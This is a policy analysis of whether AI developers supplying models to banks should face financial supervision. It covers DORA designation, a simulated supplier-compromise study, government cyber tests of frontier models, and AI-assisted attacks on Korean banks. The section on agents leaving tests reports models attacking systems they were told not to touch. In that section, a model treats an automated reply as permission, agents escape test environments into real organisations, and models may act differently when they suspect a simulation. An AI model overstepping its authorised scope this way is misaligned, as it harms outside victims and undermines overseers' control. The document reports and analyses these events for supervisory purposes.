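Banks can often use a developer's model through a cloud company without a contract with the developer. The cloud company may be on the list when the developer is not, and it is unsettled whether the oversight then reaches the developer.

Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities could look more closely at such companies by assessing how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. An examiner could, for example, ask Amazon what it would do if Anthropic withdrew a model that Amazon offers to banks. The examiner would learn how well Amazon had prepared, but much less about how Anthropic tests new versions or how likely it is to withdraw a model.

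The European agencies could also designate the developer itself, since DORA's criteria include reliance through subcontractors. They would need to know which banks use the model to do this. The registers should show the subcontractors behind critical functions, but the ESRB has warned that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain.

Banks that use a model through a cloud company may be able to keep working through an outage at the developer if the cloud company runs its own copy of the model. The copy does not protect them from a fault in the model, and does little to protect them from a government order to stop supplying it.

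### A simulated attack on an AI supplier

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) tries to estimate how far losses could spread if an attacker compromised an AI supplier. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software to fight financial crime. The study uses invented data on 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, with 2,476 service links between suppliers and banks and 1,400 financial exposures among the banks. A few suppliers have most of the links, and the largest serves 194 of the banks.

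The attacker starts with one supplier, and the simulation then runs for 30 days. On each day:

1. The compromise can spread to other suppliers that share a bank with one already affected. Affected suppliers can also recover by installing a patch.
2. Affected suppliers can impair the banks they serve. This is more likely if a bank sends a lot of its work through the supplier and depends heavily on AI.
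3. Impaired banks pass losses to other banks that are exposed to them. A bank defaults if those losses exceed a set share of its capital.

The table gives the average results.

| What the attacker compromises | Banks impaired at the peak | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical suppliers | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One supplier of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One minor supplier | 12 | None |
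| Two of the most critical suppliers at once | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of the most critical suppliers, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion |

A loss of $1,612 billion is 3% to 4% of the simulated banks' total assets, and about eight banks default. The most critical suppliers score about three times as high for importance as the middling ones, but compromising them causes losses about eight times as large, partly because their customers include more of the biggest banks. Concentration does far more damage than the number of attacks in this simulated system, where compromising ten minor suppliers at once impairs only about 27 banks and causes almost no losses.

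Leytes wants supervisors to set firm limits on how long the most important suppliers can take to patch. In the model, the supplier sets that time and the bank can't change it, which is a good argument for overseeing suppliers directly. In December, Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, similarly suggested that regulators might eventually consider deadlines for installing security patches.

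The dollar figures deserve much less weight. Leytes writes that the data are not calibrated to any country or supplier and that nobody should read the results as a forecast for a real institution. The most doubtful assumption is that a compromise can spread between two suppliers because they share a customer. With the paper's settings, each compromised supplier would infect about 23 others in the early stages (a 10% chance of spreading × 41 connected suppliers ÷ an 18% chance of recovery). After an attack on a top supplier, 43 of the 60 suppliers are compromised at the peak. Someone who breaks into an AI developer doesn't normally gain access to the separate company that scores a bank's loans. If compromises spread less, the losses would presumably be much smaller.

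The model also treats outages, tampering and data theft alike once they reach a bank. Supervisors would want to tell them apart because staff notice an outage within minutes, while an AI model that an attacker has altered to ignore certain frauds could keep approving payments for weeks.

Leytes also built an early-warning tool that ranks suppliers by the danger they pose. Given one supplier that set off a cascade and one that did not, it ranks the dangerous one higher about 82% of the time. But Leytes decided which suppliers were dangerous using a formula based largely on their importance, their patching times and the severity of their past incidents, and the tool receives the same kinds of information. The test therefore shows that the tool can partly recover Leytes's own formula. Supervisors could learn more by rerunning the simulation with the links in the DORA registers instead of the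 invented ones.

### Attackers are customers too

The biggest weakness of supplier oversight is that it covers the service a developer provides to banks, while much of the alarm since April has been about what attackers might do with the same model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions had warned Bessent that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems vulnerable. If a criminal used an OpenAI model to attack those systems, OpenAI's reliability as a supplier to banks would not help. A developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no bank customers couldn't qualify as critical to banks, however useful its model was to attackers.

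Supporters can reply that other laws deal with misuse. The European Commission can investigate a dangerous model under the AI Act, so financial overseers only need to cover the part that the Commission is unlikely to understand. Some of the overseers' work would also help prevent misuse. For instance, good security at the developer makes the model that banks use harder to steal as well as harder to tamper with.

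This is a fair defence of supplier oversight, but it includes the concession that designating a developer as a supplier won't tell a bank supervisor what a new model can do for an attacker. Overseers can demand the information they need to judge the service, but a developer could argue that tests of its model's hacking ability have nothing to do with whether a bank's fraud checks will keep running.

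Oversight would also have limited value if a government ordered a developer to withdraw a model, as the United States did in June. A European agency can't exempt an American company from American export law. *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI* (Viswanathan and Wadehra, 2026), by two Indian lawyers, notes that developers' contracts typically make an exception for direct orders from a regulator, so a bank may have no claim against the developer. The lawyers also doubt that banks could run such models themselves, because few have the hardware. An overseer could still ask whether the developer would give customers notice when the law allows it, and whether those customers could move their work elsewhere in time.

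### Is the dependence deep enough?

Banks may not yet rely on AI developers heavily enough to justify designating them. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor wrote in April that a provider of AI services could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. She said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that created systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the ESRB's secretariat, likewise said in December that AI companies would become eligible for designation as financial institutions used the technology more widely.

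Under DORA, a supplier's importance depends on whether banks rely on it for critical or important functions and how quickly they could switch to something else. Usage figures don't measure either. In a survey reported in Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry relied on OpenAI, but a bank that uses ChatGPT to summarise meetings can do without it for a week.

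The European process is slow, so waiting for proof delays oversight further. Suppose many banks move their fraud checks to one developer's model in May 2026. If the agencies follow their 2025 schedule, collecting registers in spring and publishing their list in November, the change will first appear in the spring 2027 registers and the developer will join the list that November. By then, the banks will have depended on the developer for 18 months without direct oversight.

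Voluntary applications could shorten the delay, and Andries' remark suggests that some developers might apply. They may hope oversight will reassure cautious banks, although Blake has said that designation implies no judgement about a service's quality or security. The British test is also based on what a failure *could* do and requires no minimum number of customers, so the Treasury could act before every large bank depends on a developer. Designation applies to the company rather than a particular model, so it would remain useful after the developer replaces the model that prompted it.

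Some of the work can start without designation. An industry task force supported by the Bank of England has published a "shared responsibility model", an agreed structure for AI providers and financial firms to manage security risks between them. Developers don't have to follow it, but a bank could use it in contract negotiations.

### Who would examine a developer?

The European agencies planned to start in 2026 with about 30 supervisors for 19 suppliers, according to PayTechLaw. That is fewer than two per supplier, although national authorities also lend staff. Few of these supervisors will have trained or tested a frontier model. In the survey that Global News reported, only two in ten regulators described their own use of AI as advanced, and financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors.

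Examiners can do much of the job without understanding how a language model works. They can ask whether a developer has a second data centre, how long its last recovery test took and how it tells customers about an outage. Supervisors already ask cloud companies such questions. The leading AI developers are young and growing fast, so they may have poor answers to some of them.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model that is better at almost everything but flags 5% fewer suspicious payments. There would be no outage to report, and each bank might assume that fewer suspicious payments were made that month. To catch the problem, an overseer would have to require tests on typical banking tasks before each release and be able to judge the results. Breeden wrote that the Bank of England was already working with Britain's AI Security Institute to understand the financial stability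 risks from frontier AI agents. Borrowing the institute's testers would probably be quicker than training bank examiners to test models, but the examiners would still have to tell the testers which banking tasks to cover.

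## Evidence of danger to banks so far

Much of the public evidence on what frontier models can do to a computer network comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them on simulated networks. These networks imitate those of ordinary companies and have fewer defences than a large bank's. Incidents at real organisations, especially at banks, are better evidence of the danger to banks, but it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to them.

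### A simulated break-in with 32 steps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model starts inside the network and has to explore it and take full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

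AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The newer version gave a firmer sign of progress by also completing a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

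Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI (2026), which ran the test with Britain's AISI, rated the model significantly below the leading models. But in other tests, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, restricting a new model delays attackers by about half a year.

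A defended bank would be a much harder target than this network. In the test, the model doesn't have to break in from outside, no security staff try to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. If a bank's staff had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each step, an attacker who made no technical mistakes would get through all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95³²). The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

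### A network with stronger defences

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a harder simulation called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute's staff spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had up-to-date security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

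GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure problem cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Chance is an unlikely explanation this time, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

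The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford. But they would first have to get past the public version's safeguards, which the institute had switched off for the test.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run bank. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A set-up mistake also let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that the simulated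 network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

For a large bank with a security team on duty all night, the most relevant ability may be evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports little progress on evasion. The model scores 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scores 100% on simulated network attacks. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict the December result for the same model. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", which developers don't define consistently either.

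### When agents leave the test

In September the institute tested whether models would attack targets they had no permission to attack. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After the testers rewrote the instructions to state clearly which systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still carried out the attack occasionally. It often asked for permission first and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

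The institute warned that a model which suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently outside it. The testers had also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. The result matters to banks mainly because they rely on the kind of open-source software that the model attacked in the simulation.

By then, agents had already entered real organisations during tests:

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
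- Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.
- Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics and read files that were not public.

AISI reported an accident of its own in an exercise of 122 runs. It documented 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI said only two of them involved its model.

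AI was clearly responsible in most of these cases, because the developers or testers ran the agents themselves. The incidents also show that a model can succeed on a real network, which addresses a common objection to simulations. But none of the named victims was a bank, and the accounts don't establish how well the victims were defended. The incidents are therefore better evidence of poor control over tests than of danger to a bank with good security.

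### The attacks on South Korean banks

From late September 2026, attackers targeted at least nine South Korean banks, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Shinhan Bank lost the most customer data among the banks that gave figures. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 people from Shinhan. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

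The FBI later put the campaign's total at about 67,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026). More than 40,000 of them must therefore have been affected through other institutions or identified later. The attackers reportedly took personal data, which criminals can sell or use for fraud. These accounts include no reports of stolen deposits or interrupted payments.

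The American security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to AI in a report on 7 October. It had examined servers and records of AI coding sessions connected with the campaign. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, together with ARTEX, an automated tool for testing network security. GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code also appear in the records.

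CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its "moderate confidence" referred to this judgement, although some newspapers reported it as confidence in its findings generally. The session records are stronger evidence that the attacker used AI. President Lee Jae Myung said more cautiously that some of the incidents showed signs of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the attacker's identity or the full extent of the breaches when the reports appeared.

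It is harder to know whether the attacks would have happened without AI. A skilled person could have broken into one of these banks by hand. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said AI lets one person attack many targets in a very short time, according to TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı*. The FBI said that attackers with limited expertise could use ARTEX, and that some intrusions elsewhere had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

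The models CrowdStrike named did not include Mythos or the unrestricted version of GPT-6 Astra, so keeping those two from the public did not protect Shinhan's customers. This weakens the case for relying on restricted access.

### Stolen money and interrupted services

India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, warned in November that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at Indian financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These attacks are closer to what supervisors fear. Other attacks in the autumn caused larger known losses but had no reported link to AI. The table draws on Türkiye Gazetesi's *Siber pandemi korkusu* for France, Taiwan and Japan, and on TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* for Britain.

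| Target | Reported harm | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indian financial and technology firms | Unauthorised payments | CERT-In calls the attacks AI-assisted |
| Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, France | More than €100 million in fraudulent transfers | None |
| Bank SinoPac, Taiwan | About $1.3 million from 419 customers, which the bank repaid in full | None |
| SMBC Consumer Finance, Japan | Possible leak of data on more than 320,000 people | None |
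| Department for Work and Pensions, Britain | Many online benefit services still down on the fifth day | Press reports call the attack AI-assisted; the government had not said who was behind it |

The French theft is the largest loss of money in the table, but happening in the same season doesn't make it evidence against AI. Investigators often need months to work out how an attack happened, though, so the lack of a known link to AI in November doesn't prove that the attackers didn't use it.

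The British case comes closest to a long outage. It concerns the benefits department rather than a bank, but people who depend on benefit payments would probably react to a five-day outage much as bank customers would.

### What defenders have gained

In June, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found by the first Glasswing partners, the largest published figure for defence. Software makers had already patched the examples Anthropic described in April, but the total doesn't show how many of the other flaws they have fixed.

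There is also evidence from systems in daily use. In a two-week exercise, staff at Britain's AISI used several frontier models to examine a copy of their own research platform. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff hadn't noticed that flaw before, even though they know security well. A bank with complicated cloud systems could reasonably expect to find similar problems.

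The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, on a trial of frontier models in government cyber defence, cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. The same limit applies to defence as much as to attack. The most informative figures from a bank would be the number of serious flaws a model had found in the bank's own programs, the share repaired and the median repair time. A high count of flaws alone could simply mean that the bank had neglected its software.

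Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, American frontier models refused to help with some of the work, so the company turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. South Korean authorities considered easing rules that keep financial firms' networks separate, so that banks could use AI for defence. Those rules are meant to keep intruders out, so easing them could give attackers more ways in.

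### Reasons for doubt

Nearly eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no AI-enabled attack was known to have brought down a bank or stopped a country's payments. The campaign in South Korea affected many institutions within weeks, but no bank run was reported. If frontier models were as dangerous as the most worried officials believed in April, one might have expected something worse by December.

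Sceptics also argue that most break-ins still come from ordinary failings, such as missed patches, weak passwords and forgotten servers. Haigh acknowledged that none of his December advice was new, and the ECB's annual review found deficiencies at most lenders. Both points are consistent with the sceptics' argument, although they don't show what caused actual breaches.

A related argument is that recent progress continues an older trend. The British institute measures the longest hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of these tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's tests of general software work gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. A planner following either trend would have expected a model like Mythos fairly soon.

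But a steady trend can still be alarming. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which means less than threefold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both forecasts, and AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure such models well.

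The security company NCC Group expects AI to make attackers and defenders slightly faster and better. It sees lasting advantages for defenders, who can use the most capable models openly while attackers have to hide. This argument is good when applied to a big American bank with early access, but weaker for the euro-area banks that couldn't get Mythos. The South Korean attacker also managed with models that anyone could obtain.

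The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the harm than about what models can do. After December, it is hard to argue that models can only break into badly defended practice networks. It is still reasonable to doubt that a break-in at one bank would become a crisis for all of them, because that also requires shared weaknesses, slow recovery and frightened customers, as in the ESRB's scenarios. The argument about ordinary failings supports both sides, since a tool that quickly finds forgotten servers makes them more dangerous.

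### The IMF's warning and bankers' fears

In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October 2026, the IMF listed a major cyber attack among several "plausible near-term catalysts" of market turmoil, along with a fall in AI-related share prices and a jump in government bond yields. The IMF said such shocks do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but could if other weaknesses amplify them, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

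According to Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats*, the IMF believes that successful attacks on critical financial institutions are becoming more likely as AI improves, and that the impact could be severe. This is a judgement about what could happen, without a probability. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told reporters that the financial system's exposure to cyber threats was partly known and "very much unknown".

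The IMF also said that in more than 70% of cases so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. This supports the ESRB's concern about shrinking patching times, but it doesn't show whether the number of such attacks rose. For example, if attackers used 200 flaws last year, 100 of them before the maker could respond, and 140 this year, 98 of them that early, the share would rise from 50% to 70% while the number of early attacks fell from 100 to 98.

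Banks' capital held up well overall in the IMF's stress test, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the test simulated a market downturn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note from June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about shared infrastructure, common suppliers and attacks too fast for people to respond to, which a test of capital doesn't measure.

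Bankers sound at least as worried. Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said on 2 December that frontier models were "accelerating massively" the speed at which attackers could target any institution, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). ING now shuts down systems at the first sign of trouble, because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours. Tonella knows his bank's defences far better than outsiders do, but he also has to persuade colleagues to accept delays to new features, which is easier if they believe the danger is great.

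In the EBA's June report, 74% of banks called cyber and data security their most important operational risk, according to Türkiye Gazetesi. That shows the fear is common, but the banks could be mistaken.

### What would change the assessment

More tests could answer part of the question. The institute plans a new version of Zero Energy in which models start either outside or inside the network, and says it will build simulations with active monitoring and incident responders. If models still succeed in most runs against a good security team, large banks will have lost their best reason not to worry. The December result will look much less serious for those banks if the team catches nine runs out of ten, but no less serious for a small supplier with nobody on duty at night.

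A confirmed attack that used one flaw to stop payments at several banks in the same week would be stronger evidence of systemic danger than any simulation. There would also be more reason to worry if investigators found that the South Korean attacker had little skill and relied on AI for most of the work, or if the unauthorised payments in India turned out to be large and hard to reverse.

South Korea has decided to inspect the security of more than 580 financial firms. If inspectors find that the attacker got in mostly through old flaws for which patches were available, the sceptics' explanation will be more plausible. It would be stronger still if banks published figures showing that repair times had fallen from weeks to hours without more outages. Another year without a serious interruption would also support the sceptics, especially if attackers had by then had models as capable as Mythos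 for several months.

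## What supervisors need from developers

Many financial authorities do not know which of the firms they supervise use AI, let alone whose models those firms depend on. The widest survey on the subject appears in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre, part of the University of Cambridge, worked with partners that include the Bank for International Settlements, the IMF and the World Bank. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the researchers collected answers from 628 organisations:

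- 203 fintechs, which are financial companies built around new technology
- 149 traditional financial firms, such as banks and insurers
- 146 companies that sell AI to the industry
- 130 central banks and other financial authorities

### What authorities can see now

About 120 of the authorities answered a question about the data they collect on AI. The table shows four of the eight subjects in that question, with rounded percentages.

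| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far firms have adopted AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Markets moving together because of AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

After an outage at a developer, an authority without the second set of figures would have to call its banks one by one to find out which had lost a service. Even if every authority with a plan carries it out, only 55% will have those figures by about the start of 2028.

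The earlier figures on reliance on OpenAI also come from this survey. Of the 615 organisations that answered, 69% used OpenAI's models. The share was 76% among financial firms (85% of fintechs and 64% of traditional firms) and 48% among authorities. Respondents could name several developers, and the researchers did not ask how long a firm could manage without each one.

In the survey, 88% of financial firms that use Google's cloud also use Google's models, compared with 35% for Microsoft and 23% for Amazon. The last two figures probably understate the overlap, because they count only Microsoft's and Amazon's own models, and both companies also sell other developers' models through their clouds. A bank that reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft depends on both companies, but the survey would list it as an OpenAI user.

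The survey has serious limits. Participation was voluntary, and the organisers found respondents through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, so keen users of AI were probably more likely to reply. Respondents assessed themselves, and more than a third of the financial firms had about 50 employees or fewer. Only two of the 130 authorities were North American, and 61% came from emerging and developing economies. Global News reported that a World Bank manager said at the launch that authorities in these economies often lack the data and skills to use AI. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the Federal Reserve or the ECB knows.

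The answers also predate Mythos Preview, and some authorities have probably started collecting data since April. But the FSB had already warned them in October 2025 about gaps in monitoring dependence on suppliers, market correlations and cyber risks, and had proposed indicators to fill those gaps, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*.

Supervisors have since asked banks for more than the ECB's July letter did. One person familiar with their thinking said in October that euro-area banks had to map how they and their suppliers use AI, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way (Khaleej Times). The same person said some firms still had significant gaps.

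In the United States, the OCC followed its questions to banks with a framework for its examiners on 4 November. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that it covers limits on what an AI system may do, human approval of important decisions, records detailed enough to reconstruct significant actions, and ways to suspend a system or reverse harm. The framework adds no requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

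### The missing information

Even a complete record of how banks use AI would omit information that only developers have. The table lists seven kinds of information that would help a supervisor judge the danger to a whole financial system. "Inferred" in the last column means that no authority appears to have publicly asked for the item, but that the need for it follows from how attacks and outages spread.

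| Information | Who holds it | What is public | Law that could compel it | Main objection | Official request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on software that banks share | Developers and government testers | General hacking scores; some flaws, usually after a patch | EU AI Act, but the power belongs to the Commission | Results could guide attackers | Inferred; Bailey's request for a briefing on Mythos comes closest |
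| Use by financial firms | Banks; developers and cloud companies for their own customers | Surveys and a few named customers | DORA, through banks' registers; US notice rules for some bank services | Customers' confidentiality | Yes: the FSB and ECB want better data, mainly from firms |
| Changes to a model | Developer | System cards for major releases; less on small updates | AI Act duty to inform companies that build on a model | Trade secrets; updates are frequent | Partly: the OCC raises the subject with its examiners |
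| Incidents and near misses | Developers and banks | Cases that developers choose to disclose | AI Act and California's SB 53 for serious incidents at developers; DORA for incidents at banks | Legal liability; unfinished investigations | Yes for British financial firms; inferred for developers |
| Notice of withdrawal | Developer, or a government that orders it | Planned retirement dates for older models | DORA's rules on contracts for critical functions | Emergencies allow no notice | Inferred |
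| Limits and logs for AI agents | Banks; their suppliers for some records | Very little | Supervisors' ordinary powers over banks | Logs contain customers' data | Yes: US agencies have asked banks |
| A developer's dependence on other suppliers | Developer | Its main cloud partners | EU and British powers over critical third parties, once authorities designate the developer | Shows attackers the weak points | Partly: DORA registers cover some subcontractors; the rest is inferred |

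Authorities have made most of their requests to banks, which can't supply the first item and usually learn about changes and withdrawals only when the developer tells them. Under the laws that apply to developers, the information mostly goes to other bodies. Developers report serious incidents to the European Commission or to California, for example, and bank supervisors have no general right to see those reports.

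Test results would be most useful if they covered named products. A supervisor could list the twenty programs that most of its banks share, such as those for transferring files or connecting to payment networks, and ask, for each one, whether anyone had tested the new model on it, how many serious flaws the model found, how many of those an outsider could reach, and when patches would be ready. The ESRB could not estimate how many extra patches banks should expect. Even rough answers for these programs would help a bank decide whether to hire two or twenty more people to test patches.

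Figures on use are hard to compile because developers and cloud companies each see only some of the customers. Suppose a developer sells a model directly to 30 banks, and two cloud companies sell it to 25 and 20 banks. The three customer lists have 75 entries in total, but if 20 banks each appear on two lists, only 55 banks use the model. To find the duplicates, a supervisor needs all three lists, with the same identifying code for each bank. It also needs to know what each bank uses the model for, which only the bank can report reliably.

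Small changes to a model matter because a bank may have tested the system before they were made. The OCC recognises that a single test may not be enough when updates, new instructions or a supplier's modifications alter how a system behaves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). In the final version of its sound practices, published on 15 October, the FSB similarly warns that agents' abilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank controls most of the tools and prompts, but it depends on the developer to tell it when the underlying model changes.

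It would also help supervisors to know about near misses at developers. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has had models act against outside systems without permission during tests. A developer may stop an agent before it causes damage and fix the fault without disclosing it. Banks running agents built on the same model would want to check whether their own agents could do the same. British firms will have to report near misses to the FCA, but that requirement doesn't cover those in a developer's own tests.

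The law meets practical needs least well on notice of withdrawal. Under DORA, a bank's contract for a critical function must deal with notice periods and provide for an orderly exit. That works when a developer retires an old model, but the US order of June 2026 left Anthropic no time to give notice. In such an emergency, knowing the fallback in advance would help more. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a bank that had already tested one of them could have switched within hours. A developer could tell supervisors which older models it would try to keep running, and whether the fault or legal problem most likely to force the newest model's withdrawal would also affect them.

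### A disputed payment

People can easily exaggerate how much supervisors need from developers. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) considers an operator of national payments infrastructure that uses a model it does not own for work such as sorting disputed transactions. The operator runs the business process, but the developer keeps the model and its internal records, and controls updates.

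Suppose a customer says she never authorised a payment of €900. The model reads her complaint and the payment record, decides how urgent the case is, and recommends holding the money or releasing it to the recipient. Lim identifies four kinds of harmful action in a system like this:

- an incorrect hold or release
- systematic errors in sorting disputes
- exposure of protected financial data
- a series of actions that reaches settlement operations

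If the operator wrongly releases the €900, a supervisor can learn most of what it needs from the operator's files. The files should show what the model received, what it recommended, who approved the release and whether the operator recovered the money. The supervisor can also check whether a person had to approve payments above a certain size. It needs to ask the developer only why the model misread the case and whether other customers have reported the same mistake.

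Systematic errors are harder to see, because each decision may look reasonable. Suppose the model gives low priority to 4% of genuine fraud complaints, and an update raises that to 6%. The operator can check for such changes by running a fixed set of old fraud cases, whose correct priority it knows, through the model every week. With 1,000 cases, the number of errors would rise from about 40 to about 60, which would rarely happen by chance. With 100 cases, it would rise from about 4 to about 6, but the model would make at least 6 errors in about one week in five even without the update.

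A supervisor could therefore ask how many test cases the operator uses and see the weekly results without the developer's help. But the operator would notice the problem only after the update had started affecting customers. The developer could give the operator the new version a few weeks early and keep the old one running while the operator tests it. It could also tell supervisors which other payment companies had received the update, so they could look for the same error there.

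Supervisors most need information from the developer when the risk is data exposure. The operator can show what it sent to the model and whether it removed names and account numbers first. It can also check whether the model put one customer's details into another customer's letter. But once the data reach the developer's computers, the operator can't see how long they stay there, which employees can read them or whether a subcontractor holds a copy. The contract may require deletion after 30 days, but a supervisor would need an auditor's report or an inspection at the developer to confirm this.

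A central bank would worry most about settlement, but the supervisor can get most of its assurance about settlement from the operator. If the dispute system has no password for the settlement system and no network connection to it, a mistaken recommendation can't move money between banks. An examiner can ask the operator to try sending a settlement instruction from the dispute system and check that it fails. The developer matters only if it runs some of the agent's tools on its own computers, because a new tool could open a route to the settlement system that the operator had not checked.

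Lim also simulated 1.35 million dispute cases, varying what the operator could see and control. Complete logs helped the operator understand what had happened. Owning a checkpoint that every action had to pass let it stop risky actions beforehand. Access to the model's internal records and control over versions improved diagnosis afterwards. Lim says these simulated cases are not evidence about real payment systems. But the distinction between stopping an action and diagnosing it makes sense in practice, because an operator can block a payment without understanding the model's reasoning, though it may then struggle to prevent the same error from recurring.

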